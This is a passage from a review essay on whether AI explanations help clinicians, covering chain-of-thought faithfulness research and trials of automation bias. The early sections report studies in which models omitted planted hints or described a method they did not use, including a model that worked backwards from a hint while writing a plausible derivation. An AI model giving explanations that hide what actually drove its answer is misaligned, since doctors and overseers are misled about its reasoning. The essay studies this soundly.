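Outside medicine, researchers disagree about what an omission from a model's explanation proves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must affect the answer, and the answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else. The chain must also include every critical cause of the answer, though not every computation, and the reasoning must be sound.

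They argue that current models often fail these conditions, partly because of their design. A model runs many computations in parallel, whereas a written explanation is a single line of argument. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with stored addition facts. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Another study planted hints in questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

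Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. It classified 217 of them as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain shows how the model works. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 (40%) did so. The medical sample is small, but the researchers checked it by hand.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short account of a huge parallel computation must leave things out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Given more room to write, models mentioned the hint far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning text, so the text may help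 cause the answer even when it omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that every chain is faithful.

This reply rebuts the claim that a chain of thought plays no part in the answer if it leaves out a hint, but it helps a doctor less. An explanation that omits a hint responsible for the diagnosis does not name what drove the answer, so it is unfaithful even if every sentence in it played some part. The doctor also reads a short version of the reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues asked for two to four sentences in their hint test, which is about what a busy clinic would want. Lack of space can't be the whole reason for the omissions, since Claude was the only model with an output limit (300 tokens) and the only one that mentioned the hints.

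Another defence of chains of thought is that models need the intermediate steps to solve hard problems. The large gains in accuracy from step-by-step prompting seem to support this. But Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved after writing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, so part of the gain may come from extra computation rather than the content of the steps. They accept that chains may be more faithful on harder tasks and say researchers should test this task by task. Much of clinicians' use is for everyday questions, where the model may already have the answer before it writes any steps.

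Some researchers think faithfulness matters less than usefulness. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient because the case resembles one in its training data, then explains the diagnosis from textbook medicine. The explanation is not faithful, but the doctor can check the textbook argument, and if it is sound, the doctor has good grounds for the diagnosis. This is the best reason to show explanations at all, but it depends on the doctor treating the explanation as an argument to check, not as a report of what happened inside the model. Barez and colleagues worry that the doctor will trust the explanation too much, and that an unfaithful one can hide an error the model makes repeatedly.

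### What the study of model internals has given clinicians

Interpretability researchers try to bypass the written explanation by recording the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They switch off or replace some of them and see whether the answer changes. In one case, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a normal-looking derivation, but tracing its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. Similar tracing might show that a diagnosis began with a nurse's note.

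Clinicians have no such tool yet. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that tested a model's internal representations in this way, although a single reviewer screened their sources and could have missed one. According to Barez and colleagues, the detailed methods need a lot of computing power, do not scale to the largest models, and produce results that even experts struggle to interpret. They also usually run after the doctor has made her decision.

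When researchers disable one route to an answer inside a model, another can take over. They call this the Hydra effect. The answer can therefore stay the same even if the model was using the disabled route.

Some developers are trying to design models that are easier to trace, for example by forcing most of the connections to zero. These models have simpler internal circuits but perform worse for their size, and matching the ability of an ordinary commercial model this way is currently impractical. So far, this research has helped clinicians only indirectly, by showing that a model can describe a method it did not use.

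### What a clinician can check

The coherence of an explanation is a poor guide to its accuracy. In another part of their study, Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians rate the three models' answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. On a five-point scale, the models' average scores for logical consistency were almost the same (4.10, 4.06 and 4.02), but their scores for medical accuracy differed more (4.03, 3.65 and 3.49).

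Individual claims in an explanation are easier to test. The doctor with the chest-pain patient can look for the 2024 heart scan in the record and find that it isn't there. She can confirm that the pain changes with breathing and recognize that this doesn't distinguish a strained muscle from a clot in the lung. If the tool cites a guideline, she can open it and see whether it covers a patient like this one. She is checking facts about the patient or the evidence, so these checks work whether or not the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

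She cannot tell from the explanation that the word "muscular?" produced the suggestion. If she suspects that it did, she can delete the word and ask again several times, since a single changed answer could be chance. This tests only an influence she already suspects, and few doctors in an emergency department would have time for it. It also would not reveal the knee replacement, which the summary omits.

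## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

An explanation that doesn't reveal how a model reached its answer could still help a doctor decide whether to follow that answer. Ideally, doctors who read explanations would accept more of the right suggestions and reject more of the wrong ones. To test this, researchers have to compare the decisions doctors make when they see only a suggestion with those they make when they also see an explanation, separately for right and wrong suggestions.

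Accuracy averaged over all cases can be misleading, because an explanation can raise it without helping doctors tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. Suppose a tool is right for 80 of 100 patients, and an explanation makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to accept any suggestion. They then accept eight more correct suggestions and two more wrong ones, so overall accuracy probably rises.

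Many studies leave out part of this comparison. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a count in which only three of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to skin cancer images measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* says that research on LLMs, similarly, mostly tests whether the diagnoses are correct and neglects how the explanations influence physicians.

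### Heat maps and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that deliberately gave clinicians some bad advice from AI. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, to set a baseline (HealthDay News, 2023). Six came with predictions from image models, some of which were systematically biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with heat maps as explanations, and 231 saw the predictions alone.

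Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions and heat maps. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions, and adding heat maps did not undo the harm. The 4.4-point gain is weak evidence about explanations because it combines the effects of the predictions and the heat maps. The result for biased models is more informative, because heat maps are supposed to expose a model that relies on something irrelevant. To benefit from them, clinicians would have had to notice that the heat map highlighted an odd place and then distrust a diagnosis that might otherwise have seemed reasonable.

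Heat maps may add little to good predictions either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

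### Four kinds of support for skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of explanation formats. It was first released as a preprint, and the final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the study, 623 lay people decided whether a mole was a melanoma or harmless, while 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diseases from a photograph. Each participant judged 12 images, with and without AI. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images for the lay people and about 9.5 for the physicians.

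The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of support. One group saw only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. The other groups also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an LLM that can interpret images. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it, so the explanation supported the classifier's answer even when that answer was wrong.

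The table shows how each kind of support changed the lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. In every row, the loss is 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. The formats therefore seem to have changed how readily people followed the AI much more than how well they judged whether it was right. The losses exceed the gains partly because people who are right 70% of the time unaided have more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

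The LLM explanation still improved accuracy overall, but only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If people responded the same way to a model that was right less than about 58% of the time, the explanation would lower their overall accuracy. Ghassemi, an author of both this study and the 2021 warning about explanations, also says in Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the lay users did better because they relied on the models and the team had trained very good ones.

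The table's evidence that LLM explanations caused extra harm is limited, because each lay person saw only two wrong predictions and the effect was only just significant (p = 0.035). The percentages also count a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which spares people needless worry and appointments but doesn't find more cancers.

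The explanations seldom invented a feature and more often applied a real criterion to something ambiguous in the picture. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but some benign moles are asymmetric too. A lay person who checked the reason against the picture could easily have found it convincing.

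### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever the format. Zewe's article on the published version adds that physicians "performed best" with a prediction and no explanation. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the LLM explanation. The preprint treats this difference as not statistically significant, and so does the published paper, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The preprint's confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the LLM explanation to 4.4 points better. The physicians may have done better without the explanation, but the study had too few of them to establish this.

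A larger problem for the claim of resilience is that, without AI, the physicians put the correct disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would count as unaffected. The share of physicians who adopted the AI's wrong answer would measure resilience better.

The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. With AI, they put the correct disease first about 33% of the time, although the AI was right about 79% of the time. So when the AI was right, they must have put another disease first more than half the time. The correct disease was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time, so they often listed the AI's suggestion lower down. This looks like general caution towards the AI, which protects against wrong suggestions but also leads physicians to discount many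 right ones.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as evidence that resistance grows with clinical experience. The comparison is useful, but part of it depends on a poor measure. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if all of their correct answers came on images where the AI was also correct. The AI was wrong on only two or three images, so a physician who ignored it completely and got 11.5% of images right would still have about a three in four chance of missing all of them. The label therefore reflects a lack of knowledge as well as deference. This may partly explain why deferential participants did worse without AI, which Xu and colleagues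 take as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead.

Columbia DBMI also reports that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. In the preprint, the largest increase in deference was 19 percentage points, among physicians who read LLM explanations. But each of the eight conditions had about 19 of the 153 physicians, so 19 points is about four people. Seeing the suggestion first did not significantly change final accuracy.

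The LLM explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence better reflected their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who is less sure of her wrong diagnoses is more likely to order another test or ask a colleague. For lay people, LLM explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

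### Misleading explanations and medical students

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested deliberately misleading explanations. They gave 25 questions in the style of the American licensing exam to 111 medical students who had finished their foundation courses but had not started their main clinical placements. A third of the students had no help, a third read correct AI-generated explanations, and the rest read misleading ones that often built a false conclusion on accurate premises.

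Solan's *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results by group. The last column below is calculated from the reported share of wrong answers that matched the option the misleading text promoted.

| What the students read | Chose the right answer | Chose the wrong answer that the misleading text promoted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | about 20% |
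| Correct explanation | 23% | about 23% |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | about 64% |

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm decisions more than correct ones help. The harm is clear, but the lack of benefit is odd, because students with no explanation did about as well as guessing among four or five options and so had plenty of room to improve. Yet those who read a correct explanation chose the right answer no more often than the trap, while those who read a misleading one followed it about 64% of the time. The correct and misleading texts were similar in length and format, so fluency can't explain the gap. The misleading texts may have pointed to one option more plainly, in which case the imbalance reflects how the researchers wrote the texts more than how explanations work in general.

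No group saw an answer without an explanation, so the trial can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer itself. Average confidence on a three-point scale was 1.42 without an explanation, 1.90 with a correct one and 1.92 with a misleading one. Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who read misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so their level of confidence would not have helped them spot their errors.

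In an editorial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) suggest that the setting may have mattered, because these students worked alone on exam questions. They contrast the trial with a study of 372 senior students who used AI on the wards under supervision. Students who engaged more with the AI rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, and those with higher AI literacy ratings also tended to rate their critical thinking higher. These self-ratings don't show that the students caught more errors.

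*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, 2025) reports that explanations raised the accuracy of 257 medical students by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Given those figures, explanations improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than 44% of the time, though they still make its errors harder to reject.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

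Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that explanations can help specialists, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They trained a classifier partly on images that dermatologists had annotated, so that it could name established features of melanomas or benign moles and mark them on the image. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 magnified images, first with the classifier's predictions alone and later with its explanations as well. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a small but statistically significant gain of about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

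Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the same images again. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but a group that saw only the predictions in both rounds would have settled the question.

The study does not report accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, but the split can be roughly estimated from how often dermatologists agreed with the classifier. When there are only two possible diagnoses, accuracy rises if dermatologists accept more right predictions, which raises agreement, or reject more wrong ones, which lowers agreement. In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, agreement rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. If those cases are typical, about 2.3 points of the 2.8-point gain in accuracy came from accepting more right predictions, and only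 about 0.5 from rejecting more wrong ones.

The dermatologists evidently looked harder at images when they disagreed with the classifier, both in the round without explanations and in the round with them. Eye-tracking showed that without explanations, their eyes stopped an average of 14.2 times per image when they agreed and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the rounds in the cases where the classifier was wrong.

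### Expertise, form and ease of checking

Xu and colleagues attribute their split result mainly to expertise. They argue that a physician checks an explanation against a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a lay person uses the explanation to form one. This is plausible, and the medical students' results partly support it, but other experiments fit it less well. All of Jabbour's participants were working clinicians, and biased predictions misled them with or without heat maps. Among Chanda's dermatologists, years of experience had no relation to how much the explanations helped. Khanna found that overconfident novices gained the most overall, while competent participants who were appropriately uncertain were harmed the most, losing 12.4 points when the AI erred. A doctor who knows she might be wrong has good reason to listen to advice, so bad advice can also mislead her.

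The form of an explanation affects how persuasive it is. When the AI was right, Xu's lay participants followed it more after a poor LLM explanation than after a poor heat map or a poor set of similar images. Zewe reports that these participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The amount of explanation may matter too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier study by Chanda's group, found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy. That system displayed every explanation it generated, including doubtful ones, whereas the 2025 version displayed only the one with the highest confidence. The later study also had a better classifier and gave the dermatologists fewer tasks, so the shorter explanations may not be the reason for its better results.

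Ease of checking fits the results better than either of these, although none of the experiments varied it directly. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has a particular feature in a marked spot can look there and check. A heat map gives her no specific claim that she could find to be false. The lay person who read that a mole's two halves didn't match could confirm this, but didn't know that it can also be true of harmless moles. Checking an explanation is therefore useful only when it makes a claim definite enough to be wrong and the reader knows what follows if the claim is right.

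In the chest-pain case, the tool's claim about a normal heart scan would pass this test, because the doctor can look for the scan in the record. The physicians in Xu's study and the dermatologists in Chanda's had only a picture, and the students in Teng's had only an exam question, so they had no record to check. Researchers could test the idea by giving doctors the same wrong suggestion with two sets of reasons, one they can check in the patient's record and one they can't.

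## How far clinicians follow wrong advice

A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. To measure the harm from wrong advice, researchers need to know how often doctors are right with no advice, with correct advice, and with wrong advice. Several of the best-known experiments leave out the no-advice measurement.

### What a clinician gains and loses

In an invented example, a tool gives the right diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients. Working alone, a clinician correctly diagnoses 68 of those 90 patients and 7 of the other 10, or 75 in total. With the tool, she correctly diagnoses 85 of the 90 and 3 of the 10, or 88 in total. She is much more accurate overall, even though she gave up four of her seven correct diagnoses in the cases where the tool was wrong.

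Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the tool is right. Correct advice raises her accuracy by 17/90, or about 19 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by 4/10, or 40 points. If the tool is right in a share p of cases, her accuracy changes by

p × 0.19 − (1 − p) × 0.40

This is zero when p is 0.40 ÷ (0.19 + 0.40), or about 0.68, so the tool helps her only if it is right in more than about 68% of cases.

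| How often the tool is right | Correct diagnoses gained per 100 patients | Correct diagnoses lost per 100 patients | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17.9 | 2.0 | +15.9 |
| 90% | 17.0 | 4.0 | +13.0 |
| 80% | 15.1 | 8.0 | +7.1 |
| 68% | 12.8 | 12.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 11.3 | 16.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | 9.4 | 20.0 | −10.6 |

The lower rows matter even for a tool that is right 90% of the time, because that figure is an average. If the tool is right for only 60% of patients with rare diseases, the clinician would do better without it for those patients, and the overall gain of 13 would not show this.

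The calculation also treats all diagnoses as equally important. If each of the four lost diagnoses mattered more than about four times as much as each of the 17 gained, the tool would do more harm than good even at 90%. The calculation also assumes that the clinician is equally likely to follow advice however often the tool is wrong. She would probably become warier of a tool that kept making mistakes, but only if she found out about them, and emergency doctors often don't learn what happened to a patient after discharge.

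### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Before LLMs, the best-known evidence came from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

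Radiologists at every level of experience rated mammograms less accurately when the suggestion was wrong, but the drop was smallest among the most experienced. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

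The gap between the two figures overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because it uses correct advice as the baseline rather than no advice. In the invented example above, the clinician is right in 94% of cases with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. The gap is 64 points, but wrong advice lowered her accuracy by only 40, because she would have been right in 70% of those cases without advice. Sánchez adds that a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases errs far more often than those in clinical use, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences.

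*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include unaided readings, and wrong advice had no overall effect on its most experienced readers. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there. For the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in only 7 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, the result could reflect the individuals as much as their experience. A false mark is also easier to check than a BI-RADS rating, because an expert can look at the marked vessel and see that it is normal.

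More advanced residents were also less prone to automation bias in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents. Their odds of showing it were about one-eleventh those of less advanced residents. The residents read written descriptions of breast images, not the images themselves, and because the group was small, so large an effect may well shrink in a bigger study.

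AI can also lead to errors of omission, in which clinicians miss a problem because the AI gave no warning. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. A record summary that leaves out an operation could have the same effect or a worse one, because a doctor who reads the summary may never open the record, whereas a radiologist still sees the whole image.

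### Planted errors and trained physicians

In a randomised trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether physicians who had learned about the weaknesses of LLMs would still follow bad advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, preprint; trial published in *NEJM AI*, 2026). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the cases.

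Blinded physicians scored the answers on their list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

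These averages appear to include the three cases with sound recommendations. If both groups scored equally well on those, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without AI. The 14 points therefore include both the harm from physicians abandoning sound judgements and the loss of the help that correct advice would have given them. The trial shows that errors in the advice made physicians' answers worse, but not whether physicians would have done better without AI.

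The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the course. Ashoo writes that AI literacy training made no difference to the bias, but untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 25. Sánchez makes the same objection. The trial does show that a 20-hour course did not remove the bias, which is useful for a hospital that plans to rely on training alone. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a further countermeasure in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

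Greater confidence may make wrong advice harder to notice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the software than without it, but their confidence did not depend on whether its suggestion was correct. The paper calls the rise in confidence significant, though the p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

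### A copilot that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a setting closer to a working clinic and also measured how physicians did without the advice. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o from a script. A separate GPT-4o assistant, which could search more than 1,000 guidelines, listened to the conversation. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the physician could see the assistant's suggestions as they changed. In the other 120, the assistant still ran, but its suggestions were hidden.

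The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. They included the right one in 65% of consultations without the assistant and 75% with it. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer on average.

The assistant always ran, so the researchers could see how often physicians agreed with its suggestions by coincidence. The next table shows the physicians' first-choice diagnoses. The last row is calculated by subtraction, assuming that any diagnosis matching a correct suggestion was itself correct.

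| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations in which the assistant was right | 73 | 89 |
| Physician's diagnosis matched the right suggestion | 47 (64%) | 73 (82%) |
| Consultations in which the assistant was wrong | 47 | 51 |
| Physician's diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 19 (40%) | 29 (57%) |
| Physician's diagnosis was right although the suggestion was wrong | 14 (30%) | 6 (12%) |

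Wrong advice may have caused about eight of the 29 cases in which physicians saw it and made the same mistake as the assistant. Physicians who were not shown the assistant's suggestions still made the same mistake 40% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled both. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 would have happened anyway. Without this comparison, all 29 would have looked like overreliance. The estimate of eight is uncertain, since the adjusted difference was 17 percentage points with a confidence interval from −3 to 37.

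Visible suggestions raised agreement with the assistant by roughly 17 points whether it was right or wrong. Like the explanations that Xu and colleagues gave lay people, they seem to have made users more willing to follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad.

These figures also fit the calculation above. Visible suggestions raised first-choice accuracy from 64% to 82% when the assistant was right and lowered it from 30% to 12% when it was wrong. At those rates, the assistant had to be right in about 51% of consultations to help. It was right in 62%, so the gain in first-choice accuracy was small (from 50.8% to 56.4%) and could be due to chance. The 51% estimate is rough because it ignores differences among physicians and cases.

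The gain was larger when physicians could list three diagnoses. A physician can then add the assistant's suggestion without giving up her own. Keeping both is more useful if she can order tests to tell them apart than if she has to decide straight away whether to send a patient home.

Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that AI misleads doctors who need no help, because the method could produce the same pattern by chance. The researchers defined an easy case as one that physicians usually got right without AI, and each case had only about three such consultations. If all three physicians happened to get a case right, it counted as easy, and accuracy with AI could only stay the same or fall, with the reverse true for cases that all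 three got wrong. The researchers acknowledge this problem and treat the result as exploratory.

Two other features of the study probably make the assistant look better than it would in practice. Physicians without it could not consult guidelines or any other reference, and the researchers chose cases for their difficulty. The study's listed affiliations also include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

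### Finding a false statement in a longer text

In most of these experiments, the wrong advice was a diagnosis or a rating that the clinician could compare with her own. When a hallucination appears in otherwise accurate text, she first has to notice which sentence to doubt. Ashoo describes a study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians read medical information that GPT-4o had generated for simulated encounters. They detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians were no better at finding hallucinations when more was at stake for the patient.

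The last result may be the most worrying. A clinician with little time could reasonably skim the harmless parts of a summary and check the dangerous ones, such as drug doses and allergies. If the juniors had done this, they would probably have caught more of the serious errors.

Asgari and colleagues found 84 major hallucinations in 450 consultation notes. At a detection rate of 15.8%, clinicians would have missed about 71 of them. A doctor reviewing a note of her own consultation would probably do better because she remembers what the patient told her, but she wouldn't have that advantage with a summary of old records.

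The 15.8% detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a reader who doubted every sentence would detect every hallucination without being able to tell true sentences from false ones. It also matters whether the clinicians knew to look for errors, since people in a clinic get no such warning. The share who found none depends on how many hallucinations each clinician saw. If every clinician had a 15.8% chance of catching each hallucination, about 42% would find none among five, but only 13% would find none among twelve. The share who found none is therefore not enough to show that some clinicians were unusually careless.

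### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias, but few experiments with LLMs have varied one cause while holding the others constant.

One reason clinicians follow wrong advice is that checking it takes time. Ashoo divides checking an AI answer into three tasks. A physician can quickly confirm that a cited source exists and contains the claim. It takes longer to judge whether the model has interpreted the source correctly, including its limitations and the patients it excluded. To judge whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient, she may have to work through the whole problem herself. If checking takes as long as that, the tool saves her little time, and a busy physician has good reason not to check.

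The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez uses the same idea to explain why the benefit of AI is clearer for mammograms and colonoscopies, where a doctor can look at the marked spot, than for open-ended diagnosis. He calls this a hypothesis because no study in his review tested it directly. The aneurysm study is consistent with it, although the software in that study marked images rather than writing text.

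Time pressure makes advice harder to check. The physicians in the Qazi trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and those in the copilot simulation took about six minutes per consultation, but neither study varied the time available. The closest evidence with an LLM is an analysis of physicians' workload in the copilot study. The assistant seemed to improve accuracy less when a physician had completed more consultations in the previous two hours. The difference was not statistically significant, and the analysis measured overall accuracy, not how readily tired physicians accepted wrong suggestions.

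Clinicians may reasonably come to trust a tool after seeing it give correct advice, but these studies don't show that this trust makes them more likely to follow wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues made their first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but they had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so they can't show that it made a difference. An earlier experiment varied the order of right and wrong suggestions, and according to *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, the order did not affect how readily physicians accepted later ones. In the copilot study, the assistant's benefit appeared to grow as physicians worked through their 20 cases. They may have come to trust it more or simply learned how to use it, or the trend could be due to chance.

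Trust in an AI tool might do less harm if doctors lowered it when the evidence contradicted the tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. Physicians gave a drug to a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had labelled as either highly or weakly sensitive to it. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. The physicians saw the result after each treatment, which gave them enough information to discover the error, but they struggled to learn from these results.

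It can be difficult for a physician to notice that an AI system's labels are meaningless. Suppose 10 of 20 patients labeled "highly sensitive" recover, and so do 10 of 20 labeled "weakly sensitive". Comparing the two groups shows that the labels don't predict recovery. But if the physician considers one patient at a time, each recovery in the first group seems to confirm the label, and each failure could be an exception. In practice, physicians rarely have such clear totals to compare. The system in this study classified patients and did not write text, so the result is only indirect evidence about LLMs.

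Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one considers. If a tool suggests a strained muscle before the doctor has formed a view, she may look for evidence of a strain and not ask about recent surgery. A copilot that makes suggestions during the consultation could therefore influence which facts she collects as well as how she interprets them. Xu and colleagues varied when physicians saw the AI's suggestion, but their groups were too small to show whether physicians deferred more when they saw it first.

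Doctors also anchor on advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. At least some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary tendency to accept advice when unsure. However, a doctor can ask a colleague how he reached his opinion, while a model's explanation may not reflect how it produced its answer.

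Many writers blame fluency, the ease and confidence with which LLMs write, for clinicians following wrong advice. NEJM Clinician introduced the Qazi trial by asking how vulnerable physicians are to this "fluency trap", but both groups in the trial read fluent text, so it can't show what fluency contributed. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites viewpoint and survey papers for the warning about fluent and convenient output. Sánchez also found no direct test, which would give physicians the same wrong diagnosis as either a polished paragraph or a bare line of text. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test when they compared a bare prediction with an LLM explanation, but the explanation also gave reasons, which may have persuaded the lay participants more than the style did.

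### Physicians who gain little from a better model

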